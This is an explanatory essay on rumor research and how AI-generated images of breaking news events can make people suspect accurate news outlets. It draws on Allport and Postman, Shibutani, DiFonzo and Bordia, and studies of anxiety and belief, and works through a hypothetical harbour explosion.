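# How AI-generated images in breaking news turn suspicion against accurate news sources

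## What a rumor is and how a picture can turn one against the news

A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on while they try to understand an unclear or threatening situation. Rumors form around earthquakes, explosions, elections and layoffs, when people want to know more than anyone has confirmed. Researchers have studied them for more than a century, mostly as talk. Generative AI models, which produce realistic photographs and video clips from a written description, have made it easy to add a picture to a rumor. In May 2023, for example, a fabricated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and coincided with a brief dip in share prices before official denials took hold. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and the false evidence people make with them, lists similar cases up to July 2026.

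A fake picture of a news event deceives some of the people who see it, and it may also harm news organisations whose reporting is correct. Someone who sees a convincing picture of a burning building and then reads that nothing burned can reject the picture, or can conclude that the newsroom is mistaken, slow or hiding something. Here, an accurate outlet is a news organisation that reports the event in question correctly, even if it gets the next one wrong.

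### Rumor and its relatives

In research, a rumor can be true, although in ordinary speech the word suggests a falsehood. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation", which arise in ambiguous or dangerous situations and help people make sense of them and manage the risk. "Instrumentally relevant" means that the people involved find the statement useful. For example, if a dam is about to burst, they should leave town. "Unverified" means that the evidence is weak, whether or not the statement is true. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, people discussed several explanations of what had destroyed the city, including that the Allies had sprayed a fine gasoline mist and that the energy came from splitting small particles. The particle explanation was correct, but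 it was still a rumor because those who repeated it had no secure grounds for it.

News organisations can spread rumors too. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported killings, rape and chaos in New Orleans as fact, relying on statements by the mayor and the police chief that later proved unsubstantiated.

Misinformation and disinformation, unlike rumor, are false by definition. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information shared without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm. A third term, mal-information, covers genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. The labels depend on the sharer as well as the claim, so more than one can apply to the same picture. If a man fabricates a picture of a bombing to frighten people and his neighbour forwards it in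 alarm, the man is spreading disinformation and the neighbour misinformation. Both are also taking part in a rumor, and in the first hour "rumor" may be the only label an outsider can safely apply, because calling a claim misinformation requires knowing that it is false.

Gossip is evaluative talk about individuals. People use it to bond, to exclude others and to learn what a group expects, and it may be well founded. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* gives the example "Bill and Jennifer are an item", which is gossip whether the speaker saw the couple or only guessed. Some talk is both gossip and rumor. DiFonzo and Bordia cite talk about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which was gossip about private conduct and, given his office, also rumor about a matter of public importance.

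### Two views of how rumors form

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, distinguishes two conceptions of rumor in the research. In one, which might be called the transmission view, a rumor is a message that starts as an accurate eyewitness account and is distorted as people retell it. Since 1902, experimenters have tested this by having one subject describe a picture or repeat a message to a second, who repeats it to a third, and recording which details are lost and added. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who published the most thorough of these studies in 1947, found that accounts grow shorter ("leveling"), that a few details come to dominate ("sharpening"), and that the rest changes to fit what the tellers already assume ("assimilation").

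Field studies don't fit this well. Theodore Caplow, who studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. Men in danger checked what they heard and dropped unreliable people from their networks. Warren Peterson and Noel Gist, who followed the rumors after the murder of a 15-year-old girl, found that the story about the main suspect gained detail.

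On the collective view, people build the rumor together. When the usual sources do not explain an event, or people distrust the explanation they are given, those concerned pool what they know, propose interpretations and keep the one that seems most plausible. Shibutani called the result "improvised news". DiFonzo and Bordia hold a version of this view and treat rumors as hypotheses that a group discusses.

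This process is not irrational, though it can go badly wrong. German soldiers invading Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, met guerrilla tactics, and came to believe that priests were inciting civilians to murder and that machine guns stood in the church towers. They were interpreting events in Belgium through stories about the French irregulars of 1870. Shibutani concluded that much depends on how excited people are. Mildly excited people weigh reports critically and usually end up close to the facts, but intensely excited people act on reports they would otherwise question.

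The two views help explain different parts of what happens with an AI image. The collective view helps explain why a picture finds a ready audience, which depends on how ambiguous the event is, how anxious people are and how ready they are to believe. Ambiguity is one of the two factors, with importance, in a well-known formula by Allport and Postman. The collective view also applies when an accurate outlet contradicts the picture or issues a correction, because a denial has to displace an explanation that a group has already worked out for itself. The transmission view helps explain how the file spreads. A picture, unlike a spoken account, can pass through a thousand people with little change, but its context changes more easily. Someone rewrites the caption, someone else takes a screenshot that loses the data on how the file was made, and a joke gets passed on as a report.

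### What image tools can now do

By late 2026, almost anyone can produce a realistic picture of an event in seconds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, and the faster of its two new models can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite, from June 2026, takes four seconds and costs developers $0.034 per image, or 29 attempts for a dollar, according to *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*. Video from the companion model costs ten cents a second, in clips of up to ten seconds.

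Other features may matter more than price to someone who wants to fake evidence. Wu and colleagues note that some models search the web for real places before they draw, so a fake picture of a fire can include a correct street sign. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts fourteen reference images and keeps up to five people recognisable from one picture to the next, so one user can produce several apparently independent views of an event that never happened. Anyone can download Qwen-Image 2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and run it on their own hardware, where no company moderates its use. Nobody knows how many of the billions of images are used to deceive, and Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot measure it.

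### Invented scenes, edited photographs and false captions

A synthetic image is a still or moving picture that a generative AI model has made or materially altered. The simplest case is an invented scene, such as the Pentagon explosion or the pictures of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport that Reuters fact-checkers debunked in 2024. Because the scene never happened, checking the place and time has a good chance of exposing it.

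An AI edit of a real photograph is harder to catch than a fully generated image. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a model, available on every ChatGPT tier, that is better at changing only what users ask it to change. Someone could use it to add a gun to a news photograph while leaving the real street, crowd and police car as they were. A viewer who looks up the location will find that it matches.

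A false rumor can spread with a real photograph and no AI. If someone captions a photo of an old warehouse fire as tonight's airstrike, software that looks for traces of AI generation will correctly find none. Whether a picture is synthetic is therefore a separate question from whether the claim attached to it is true. In Chongqing, according to Chinese state media, authorities detained a person who had posted a fabricated video of a bridge collapse. The post correctly labeled the video as AI-generated, but the collapse it showed had not happened.

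### Trust, deserved trust and doubt

A reader can be right to lose trust in a news outlet. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rejects "more trust" as a goal and writes, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim". O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted too much when they handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Whether an outlet deserves a reader's trust depends on the outlet's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust organises the subject around the question of when trust is warranted. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), which describes an experiment on trust in the news, states that people should trust the media when they have solid reasons to, and that working out whether they do is complicated.

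So a reader who disbelieves an accurate outlet is wrong about that event, but she may not have reasoned badly. She may remember the coverage of Katrina, or the picture may be very convincing. We can calculate how much less a sensible person should trust a source that contradicts apparently solid evidence, and the drop is sometimes large.

Discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones, while general skepticism is a lower willingness to believe any item, true or false. Suppose a class believes 80 percent of true news stories and 40 percent of false ones. After a lesson on fake pictures, it believes 60 percent of the true stories and 20 percent of the false ones. The students now fall for half as many fakes, but they are no better at telling true from false, because the gap between the two rates is still 40 points. They have become more skeptical of all news, including what accurate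 outlets report.

In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, students who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking rated both true and false news as less reliable. Pictures may add to this skepticism. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis that measures discernment and skepticism separately, found that readers were more skeptical of headlines with an image than of plain text.

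### From an unclear event to a correction

Suppose people near a harbour hear a loud blast at night. The fire service has announced nothing, and the first posts disagree. Frightened residents trade guesses. Then someone posts an AI-generated image of a ship burning at the quay, and many of them stop guessing. An hour later the local newspaper correctly reports that an electrical transformer failed and that no ship caught fire. Some readers who saw the picture suspect the newspaper of carelessness or a cover-up. A few of them check by looking for other reports, running the picture through a detector or asking a chatbot. The newspaper and the port authority then publish corrections, which reach some of the people who saw the picture and convince some of the people they reach.

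In this account, an unclear event makes people anxious, a picture contradicts the accurate report, suspicion follows, and checking leads to a correction. Each of these links still needs testing, and telling them as a story makes them look firmer than they may be. Shibutani notes that in disasters many people stay skeptical and wait for authoritative news, sometimes until the last possible moment, instead of joining in the guessing. DiFonzo lists uncertainty and anxiety among the factors associated with passing rumors on, but the research behind that list mostly concerns talk, and sharing a picture with one tap may work differently. Wu and colleagues find that case reports suggest how local detail and urgent captions make an emergency image credible, but these reports do not measure the effect on audiences.

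The step from contradiction to suspicion is the least certain. Readers may stop believing the picture as soon as the newspaper contradicts it, or never see the newspaper's report. They may also have distrusted the newspaper for years and used the picture as an occasion to say so. Shibutani observed that one method of rumor control that does seem to work is convincing people that the enemy runs a powerful propaganda machine. They can then dismiss any inconvenient item as the enemy's propaganda. The same method would work against an accurate newspaper. Viewers can also become suspicious of genuine evidence, for example by dismissing real footage of the failed transformer as AI-generated.

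Checking a picture helps only if the tools give the right answer, and a detector or chatbot that gets it wrong would give a suspicious reader another reason for suspicion. The two encyclopedia articles disagree about whether corrections work. Shibutani, writing in the 1960s, considered denials usually ineffective, because a rumor does not develop unless people find it plausible. DiFonzo, drawing on several more decades of experiments, calls denying a false rumor an effective strategy overall, especially when the denial comes from a source people consider honest and knowledgeable. The readers the harbour town's newspaper most needs to reach may no longer see it that way.

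## Importance and ambiguity: when events outrun verified news

The harbour residents start guessing because a blast near their homes matters to them and nobody has explained it. In the 1940s the psychologists Allport and Postman turned those two conditions into a formula, often called the basic law of rumor:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation. Importance, i, is how much the outcome matters to the person hearing the rumor. Ambiguity, a, is how much the available evidence leaves unclear about what happened. The sign "~" means "varies with", so the formula predicts whether there will be more or less rumor, but not how many rumors there will be.

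Allport and Postman multiplied importance by ambiguity because they thought neither could produce a rumor alone. An American, they wrote, is unlikely to spread rumors about the price of camels in Afghanistan, because the subject doesn't matter to him, however unclear it is. A man who has lost a leg in a car accident cares a great deal about the injury, but he is not open to rumors about how bad it is because he already knows. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, his injury might score 10 for importance and 0 for ambiguity, which multiply to 0.

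| Person | Importance | Ambiguity | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident near the quay, before any report | 9 | 10 | 90 | 19 |
| The same resident, after a report she trusts | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Stranger in another country, before any report | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Engineer who watched the transformer fail | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Because the formula multiplies the factors, the informed resident and the distant stranger each score about a tenth as high as the worried resident. If it added them, each would score more than half as high. A newspaper can't make the blast matter less to people who live beside it, but it can remove most of the ambiguity, and according to the formula the rumor should then shrink to almost nothing.

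Importance also changes over time. Shibutani argues in *Rumor* that news matters most while people still have to choose what to do, such as whether to leave the house, and loses its urgency once the question is settled.

### Missing, conflicting and distrusted news

In a 1945 paper reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954), Allport and Postman trace ambiguity to three conditions. Authentic news may be missing, as it was for isolated troops during the war. Reports may conflict, with none more credible than another. Or people may distrust the news they have. Publishing more can fix a shortage of news but may do little for people who distrust the publisher.

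Their example of distrust is the rumors that followed the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to these rumors, the Japanese had wiped out the American fleet and taken Hawaii, and Washington did not dare to admit the damage. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were "greater", "much greater" or "no greater" than Navy Secretary Frank Knox had stated in his official report. Sixty-eight percent answered greater or much greater. Three days later President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a radio speech, and on February 25 the researchers asked an equivalent group the same question. About two thirds of the students who had not heard or read the speech thought the losses were greater. Among those who knew of it, the share was about 44 percent, 24 points lower than in the first survey.

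Students chose whether to listen, so those who did may have trusted the government more from the start. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the students who missed the speech were no more suspicious than the original sample. If the speech had only attracted the more trusting students and changed nobody's mind, those who missed it should have been more suspicious. But if only a handful had heard the speech, that increase in suspicion would have been too small to notice.

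A larger problem with calling these students rumor-believers is that the survey measured distrust of an official figure, and some of that distrust was deserved. The Navy was still keeping part of the damage secret, and the list it published in December 1942 was longer than Knox's. A student who answered "greater" could have reasoned correctly that a government at war does not announce all its losses.

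### How well the law has held up

Allport and Postman adapted the law from the psychologist Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on how people predict social and political events, rather than deriving it from data on rumors. McGregor concluded that people's wishes influence their forecasts most when the situation is ambiguous and the outcome matters to them. Allport and Postman extended this to rumors by analogy, which is plausible because a rumor is often a guess about what is going on. Two decades later, Shibutani agreed that their formula includes the important variables but said nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between them.

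A proper test would vary importance and ambiguity separately and count the rumors in all four combinations. If the factors multiply, importance should make a large difference when the situation is unclear and almost none when it is clear. If they add, importance should make the same difference in both cases.

The psychologists Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick ran a field experiment in a girls' school where the principal abruptly removed four students from class, and they planted a rumor linking the removals to some missing examinations. Schachter and Burdick (1955) reported in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* that, where confusion was widespread, the girls passed on the planted rumor far more, and came up with far more rumors of their own, when the issue was important than when it was relatively unimportant. This is good evidence that importance matters in an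 unclear situation. It leaves open whether importance stops mattering in a clear one, as it should if importance and ambiguity multiply.

Field surveys give similar results but leave more room for other explanations. Leon Festinger and colleagues traced a rumor in a housing project that a community worker setting up a nursery school there was a communist. Sixty-two percent of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28 percent of other residents. Parents of small children had more at stake, but they probably also met each other more often.

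These studies also show that importance is hard to measure. Researchers usually infer it from facts such as whether someone is a parent or a classmate, which also affect whom that person talks to. They rarely ask people to rate how much a subject matters to them on a standard scale.

The law's sharpest prediction, that rumor disappears when either factor is zero, is especially hard to check. The Social Science Research Council divides the early research into studies of rumors already in circulation and experiments that planted them. According to Fitzhugh's *The Spacetime Continuum* (2015), field studies, with a few exceptions, look back at rumors that succeeded, so researchers know little about situations in which none emerged or spread. Fitzhugh instead continuously collected Twitter messages containing words such as "tornado", along with their times and locations, which showed where people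 were not talking as well as where they were. After a severe tornado struck Moore, Oklahoma, in May 2013, the number of messages rose far above its usual level within about 300 miles and much less beyond that. People in counties with more personal ties to the stricken county also posted more.

This fits the idea that people talk about what matters to them. But Fitzhugh treats all informal communication about a disaster on Twitter as rumor, even messages repeating a confirmed weather warning, so the study measures interest in tornadoes better than it measures unverified claims.

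Another difficulty is that some definitions of rumor already assume ambiguity. Allport and Postman define a rumor as a proposition for belief "without secure standards of evidence being present", and they doubt that the word applies when a newspaper or radio report can settle the matter. *Rumors*, the later encyclopedia entry, also includes an ambiguous or threatening situation in its definition. This makes "no ambiguity, no rumor" close to true by definition, and no observation could refute it. Researchers can still test whether more ambiguity brings more rumor, and how much importance adds.

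### People who make their own ambiguity

The formula treats ambiguity as a feature of the situation that exists before anyone starts talking. In *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (2007), the sociologist Pamela Donovan argues instead that people often create ambiguity. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died in a car accident three years earlier and that a lookalike had replaced him. The public had plenty of information about McCartney, who was alive. But believers did not pool evidence with doubters to find the truth, and debunking strengthened the rumor's claim of a cover-up.

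Donovan found similar behavior in internet newsgroups that discussed stories of children abducted from shopping malls and theme parks. When doubters challenged a story, some believers replied that nobody could know how many children had been taken this way. Donovan uses the term "protective uncertainty" for keeping a question open so that the story can survive. Doubters also asked why no news outlet had reported the kidnappings. Believers had usually passed the story on without explaining this, but when asked, some said that the mall's managers or Disney had paid everyone to keep quiet.

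If Donovan is right, the law partly reverses cause and effect, because some ambiguity comes from people who want to keep believing a rumor. That probably matters more for legends that circulate for decades than for the first hour after an explosion, when events are ambiguous because nobody knows what happened. Donovan concedes that Allport and Postman drew all their examples from crises, where their law should work best.

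A different amendment concerns the audience. In 1953 the Dutch psychologist A. Chorus proposed dividing by a third factor, c, for critical sense:

R ~ i × a × 1/c

The worried resident's score of 90 stays the same if her critical sense (c) is 1 and falls to 30 if it is 3. The score never reaches zero, however large c becomes, so a critical public reduces rumor without ending it. According to Donovan, Chorus also thought that a rumor tends to become more accurate as it passes through skeptical listeners, because they check it. The soldiers Caplow studied in the South Pacific behaved this way.

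In 1965, the sociologist H. Taylor Buckner argued that how critically someone judges a rumor depends on the situation as well as the person. According to EBSCO's summary of his theory, people take one of three stances toward a rumor. Someone with a "critical set" tries to separate true from false, for instance by comparing the rumor with what she already knows. Someone with an "uncritical set" does not try, perhaps because the rumor meets a need or because she has nothing to compare it with. In a "transmission set," the rumor's truth hardly matters, as when a laboratory subject repeats a story because the experimenter asked him to. The same dockworker might judge a rumor about a ship fire critically but not one about a chemical leak.

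Buckner's theory shows how much critical ability depends on having something to check against. A resident who knows the harbour may notice that a ship in a picture is too large for the quay. Most people who see the picture don't know the harbour, so they can't make that check, however careful they want to be. Neither Chorus nor Buckner offers an agreed way to score critical sense, so their versions of the law are no easier to test than the original. All of these formulas also leave out anxiety, which later researchers made central.

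### Ninety minutes without an update

The best modern evidence on how people respond to missing news comes from a study of a shooting on a large university campus that put students under lockdown for two hours. Nickolas Jones, Roxane Cohen Silver and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2017. A few days after the shooting, they surveyed almost 4,000 students who had been in the lockdown, asking where they had looked for information and how much acute stress they had felt. They also coded the rumors that appeared on Twitter over about five hours surrounding the lockdown.

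Campus officials sent no updates for 90 minutes. UC Irvine reports that people posted and retweeted the most rumors during this gap, and that the rumors were associated with more negative emotion in the community's messages. In the survey, students who encountered more conflicting information reported more stress, as did those who relied on text messages or on social media reports from unofficial sources. *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact*, Jones's dissertation version of the study, analyzes about 3,400 of the students. It adds that those who trusted social media for critical updates had higher acute stress, and that exposure to rumors was associated with consulting Twitter for updates.

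The result is what the law predicts. Importance was about as high as it can be for everyone inside, and rumors peaked when official news stopped. But this was one event, and the gap in official news was not randomly assigned. It covered three quarters of the lockdown, so a peak in rumors at any point while students were in danger had a good chance of falling within it. The link between rumors and stress could also run in either direction, since frightened students may have searched harder for news and so seen more rumors.

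The school experiment supports the law's claim about importance, and the lockdown study supports its claim about ambiguity. Neither study varies both factors, so the claim that they multiply remains untested. The broader claim that people fill gaps in news about things that matter to them has decent support.

### What a synthetic picture does to ambiguity

A fake picture affects ambiguity differently depending on whether a person sees it before or after the accurate report. The rumor studies above did not test either effect with AI-generated images, so the predictions below are derived from the law.

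Suppose the resident sees the image of the burning ship before any newspaper has reported on the blast. Her ambiguity score was 10 because she had no idea what caused it. The image makes her nearly sure that a ship is on fire, so the score falls to 1. By the formula, her part in the rumor should drop from 90 to 9, as if she had read a trusted report, but she may well forward the image to everyone she knows.

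The puzzle arises because "ambiguity" can mean either how much the evidence leaves open or how uncertain a person feels. In most emergencies the two rise and fall together. But a convincing fake makes a viewer feel certain while the evidence about the blast remains as poor as before. She stops asking what happened and starts telling others, who are still uncertain and hear the claim from someone who sounds sure of it. A picture could therefore make each person it reaches less uncertain and still keep the rumor spreading.

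A picture can also raise an event's importance. An unexplained bang is worrying, but a burning ship might carry fuel or chemicals, so people downwind have to decide what to do. An explanation can likewise change the importance of physical evidence, as in a 1954 case described in *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023). Residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields and at first blamed vandals, perhaps teenagers with BB guns. Then people began to suspect fallout from American hydrogen bomb tests, and within a week drivers around Seattle, 90 miles away, were reporting damage too. Mostly, they were noticing dings they had previously overlooked. Anyone with a car could find pits in their own windshield, and if the fallout theory was right, those pits concerned their health.

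Spiro and Starbird, who study online rumors at the University of Washington, include "compelling" evidence such as photos, videos and first-person accounts in a framework for judging which rumors will spread. They built it from older rumor research and their own work on crises since 2010 to help officials decide which rumors need attention. The framework relies on their informed judgment that pictures matter and does not include a measurement of how much further a rumor travels with a photograph.

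Now suppose the newspaper publishes its correct report. A neighbor who never saw the picture reads that a transformer failed, and his ambiguity falls from 10 to 1. The resident who saw the picture now has two accounts that cannot both be true. If she finds them about equally credible, the accurate report raises her ambiguity back to 10 and her rumor score back to 90. Allport and Postman described this condition as conflicting news. A reader who trusts the newspaper much more than an anonymous post will discard the picture, and the rumor will end for her as it did for the neighbor.

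News reports often conflicted before AI could generate images. Ralph Rosnow and Gary Alan Fine, whose 1976 book Donovan discusses, argued that in a country with a free and divided press, outlets will contradict each other and add to the confusion. At that time, it usually took another news organization to contradict a newspaper in front of a large audience, but now one person can do it with an image generated in seconds.

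### From distrust to the next rumor

Such a conflict may cause distrust, which Allport and Postman describe as a source of ambiguity, so the two may reinforce each other. If the resident decides that the newspaper covered up a ship fire, its report on the next emergency will leave her with more doubt. She will keep guessing for longer and be more receptive to another false picture that seems to offer an answer.

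In a simple model of how a loss of trust could affect rumor, a report removes a share of the ambiguity equal to the source's credibility, which is the probability a person gives to the source being reliable. With ambiguity at 10 and importance at 9, a newspaper with a credibility of 0.9 leaves an ambiguity of 1 and a rumor score (importance times ambiguity) of 9. If its credibility drops to 0.8, the remaining ambiguity is 2 and the score doubles to 18. For a reader who already trusts the newspaper little, a drop of the same size, from 0.3 to 0.2, raises the score only from 63 to 72. On this assumption, an accurate outlet's loss of credibility raises the score by the largest proportion among its most trusting readers. Real readers may not follow this model, and nobody has fitted it to data.

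Evidence that distrust leads to rumor goes back decades, and nearly all of it is observational. Shibutani notes that people want unofficial news more when they know there is censorship, and that rumors plague all authoritarian regimes. Allport and Postman report that as the Second World War went on, Americans came to trust their news services more and rumors subsided. But the Allies were also beginning to win, which would have reduced fearful rumors even if trust in the press had not changed.

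Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that a source's past messages can weaken its later ones. In *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, Ammari (2025) examined 275,124 tweets that mentioned or addressed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention over two years, and argues that the agency's past guidance undermined its later authority. The loop requires the same kind of carry-over, but here the trouble came from the agency's own guidance, not from a fake that contradicted it. People who tweet to or about a health agency are also an unusual sample of the public.

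Donovan's abduction stories come closer to the harbour case, because the believers blamed the absence of news reports on a conspiracy. A resident who is sure she saw a burning ship could explain the lack of newspaper coverage in the same way. But the believers in the newsgroups already held a dark view of the world, and their stories did not start with a picture. The loop can start with a picture only if a single convincing fake can make someone distrust an accurate outlet she trusted before, and the studies in this section do not test whether it can.

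Trust can also stop a rumor early. Seattle's windshield rumors faded about as quickly as they had started, once scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories. Spiro and Starbird attribute the quick end to the public's high trust in those scientists and authorities, though they note that this depends on how reliable the accounts from the time are.

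## Anxiety and belief: why people pass on what they have not checked

Since the 1970s, psychologists have treated anxiety, the dread of a bad outcome, as a cause of rumor in its own right. An insurance assessor who covers a harbour and a mother who lives beside it may both care a great deal about an unexplained blast there. Allport and Postman's formula, which multiplies importance by ambiguity, could give them the same score, but the mother fears a second explosion, and she is the one texting her friends. Later work suggests that whether she believes the story matters at least as much as her anxiety.

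### Frightening rumors after an earthquake

On January 15, 1934, an earthquake struck northern India and Nepal. It killed about 8,500 people in Nepal, and estimates for India range from 7,253 to 20,000. Jamuna Prasad, an Indian psychologist trained at Cambridge, collected the rumors that followed. The historian Eleonor Marcussen describes his work in *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, the introduction to a book on the disaster. Prasad interviewed people, recorded observations, gathered newspaper accounts, and checked some of the rumors himself in the city of Patna. He continued until the end of February, when the roads reopened and people could find out how bad the damage was, and returned to the subject after aftershocks in June and August.

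Most of the widespread rumors predicted that worse disasters would soon follow. In the 1950s Leon Festinger suggested that frightened people spread these rumors because the rumors gave them a reason for the fear they already felt. He made the case a key example in his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two things they think or feel don't fit together. A man who is still shaking although his house is undamaged feels this discomfort, and a rumor of a coming flood removes it.

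Festinger's argument depends on his claim that the rumors spread among people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage. Marcussen shows that this claim is wrong. Patna suffered less than the worst-hit districts, but officials recorded almost 150 deaths in its district, and many of the city's houses and large old buildings lay in ruins. Other rumors came from Darbhanga, in the zone of heaviest damage. People there did not need a rumor to justify their fear, and it is reasonable to expect more shocks after an earthquake. Festinger may still be right that anxious people welcome claims that match how they feel, but Prasad's rumors are poor evidence for it.

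A collection like Prasad's can show what frightened people talk about, but testing whether fear made them talk more would require comparing them with calmer people in the same position.

### Adding anxiety to the theory

*Anxiety and Rumor* (Anthony, 1973) compared how often high-anxiety and low-anxiety groups passed on a rumor, using four groups of eight people. Anthony classed the groups using the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire about how anxious someone generally is. She then gave each group a rumor about a subject that concerned its members, starting with one person she chose for their place in the group's social ties. The anxious groups passed the rumor on more often, although members' later ratings of how important the subject was to them did not differ significantly between groups.

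If the topics were equally important to everyone, importance can't explain the difference. But members of a group talk to each other, so the experiment provides closer to four independent observations than 32, and one talkative group could have produced much of the result. With so few people, Anthony could also have missed a real difference in how important the topics seemed.

In 1980 Ralph Rosnow added anxiety to the theory of rumor. By 1988 he had listed four conditions that influence whether people start and spread a rumor: the outcome matters to them, they are uncertain, they are anxious, and they believe the rumor. Three of these conditions describe the person who hears about the event, whereas the older formula described the event itself.

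Belief helps explain why a resident who feels sure a ship is burning still forwards the image. On Rosnow's account, she is less uncertain but now believes something alarming, which gives her good reason to tell her neighbors.

Walker and Beckerle tested the role of anxiety by making people anxious instead of selecting anxious people. For *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission* (1987), they asked 24 college students to retake an examination orally. While they waited, half the students watched a classmate fail the test and the other half went over easy sample questions. Those who watched the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. Students repeated alarming rumors as often as reassuring ones, so they were not simply trying to cheer each other up. The experiment was small, however, and watching a classmate fail also teaches students that the test is hard, so the two groups differed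 in what they knew as well as in how they felt.

### When belief matters more than fear

By the early 2000s, researchers generally reported that the more a rumor worried people, the more they passed it on. Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, objected that this conclusion came from relatively few studies, often in situations that caused only moderate anxiety. Those studies had also compared people only with one another.

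Worriers may spread more rumors than calm people do without favoring the frightening ones. Suppose Maria is a worrier who passes on two thirds of the rumors she hears, however alarming each one is, while Tom is calm and passes on none. A researcher who compares them will find that worry goes with spreading rumors, and could wrongly conclude that Maria picks out the frightening ones.

Pezzo and Beckstead mainly compared how the same person treated different rumors, asking whether people more readily passed on the ones that frightened them. They studied two real crises, the sudden death of a college student from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. In both, belief strongly affected whether people passed a rumor on, while the anxiety a rumor caused typically had no overall effect. But belief made the most difference for the most frightening rumors.

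The table gives invented percentages of people who pass on a rumor, to show how anxiety can matter even when it seems to have no effect on average.

| Rumor | People who doubt it | People who believe it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Frightening | 15 | 65 | 40 |

The average is the same for both rumors, so anxiety has no overall effect. Belief adds 20 points to the mild rumor and 50 points to the frightening one. The real results were less tidy. In the meningitis case, for example, the effect of anxiety among people with little belief in a rumor followed a curve.

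Pezzo and Beckstead note that the result went against past theory. If fear made people stop caring whether a story was true, belief should matter least for the most frightening rumors. Perhaps people repeat a doubtful but harmless story as small talk, but hold back a doubtful story about a killer because it could cause a panic and make them look foolish. Causation may also run the other way, since people who have already told their friends a rumor may later say they believed it to avoid admitting that they spread something they doubted.

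If the finding holds for pictures, the image of the burning ship would spread because it frightens people and they also believe it is real.

Fear may also make people more likely to believe a rumor. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis*, a study of middle-aged and older people during the COVID-19 pandemic, examined a rumor about rinsing the mouth with salt water. Anxiety affected whether people passed the rumor on, partly by raising their belief in it. Holding belief constant would therefore understate the effect of anxiety.

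Some people act on a rumor without quite believing it. *How the Health Rumor Misleads People's Perception in a Public Health Emergency* describes interviews about a rush in China to buy Shuanghuanglian, a herbal remedy rumored to work against the virus. Nineteen interviewees mentioned their anxiety about the disease. Six stressed hope, and some of them doubted that the remedy worked. One buyer said, "If there is any hope, I want to have a try". Someone who forwards a picture of a burning ship with the words "not sure if this is real" may be reasoning in a similar way, since failing to warn people of a real danger could do far more harm than a needless warning.

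### Feeling powerless

In *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2002) found a much larger role for anxiety than Pezzo and Beckstead did four years later. They surveyed senior communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and the heads of public relations firms about rumors they had dealt with at work. They found that important matters, such as possible layoffs, made people anxious, and the anxiety made them talk. Uncertainty also made employees anxious by reducing their sense of control, because those who did not know what was happening felt unable to do anything about it.

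If the same is true in the harbour town, the residents are frightened partly because they don't know whether to stay or leave. Clear advice to stay indoors and close the windows might then calm them before anyone knows what exploded.

Rumors can give people some feeling of control. In their 2007 article, DiFonzo and Bordia distinguish rumors that let people act, such as a warning about a computer virus, from rumors that only make a bad event easier to bear, for example by preparing people for the worst. They cite a 1996 study of rumors on a university campus, all of which had themes that made events easier to bear.

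The corporate survey's obvious weakness is that it relied on executives to recall how anxious other people had been. An executive who remembers a rumor as a disaster will probably remember the staff as terrified too. A single survey also can't establish whether the anxiety came before the rumors or the rumors made employees anxious.

### Anxious people, anxious situations and alarming rumors

These studies seem to disagree about whether anxiety spreads rumors because they measured different kinds of anxiety. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to worry. Anxiety about the event, also called situational anxiety, is how afraid someone is because of what has happened. Rumor anxiety is how much a particular rumor frightens someone. In the harbour town, a nervous resident has trait anxiety even on a quiet day, the blast causes situational anxiety in most residents, and the image of the ship may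 add rumor anxiety.

| Study | Anxiety measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony | Trait | Anxious groups passed on an important rumor more often |
| Walker and Beckerle | About the event (an oral test) | Anxious students repeated rumors more eagerly |
| Pezzo and Beckstead, sniper shootings | About the event | Anxiety had an overall effect on transmission |
| Pezzo and Beckstead, both crises | Caused by the rumor | Typically no overall effect |
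| DiFonzo and Bordia, 2002 | Anxiety in workplace episodes, as executives recalled it | Anxiety went with more rumor activity |

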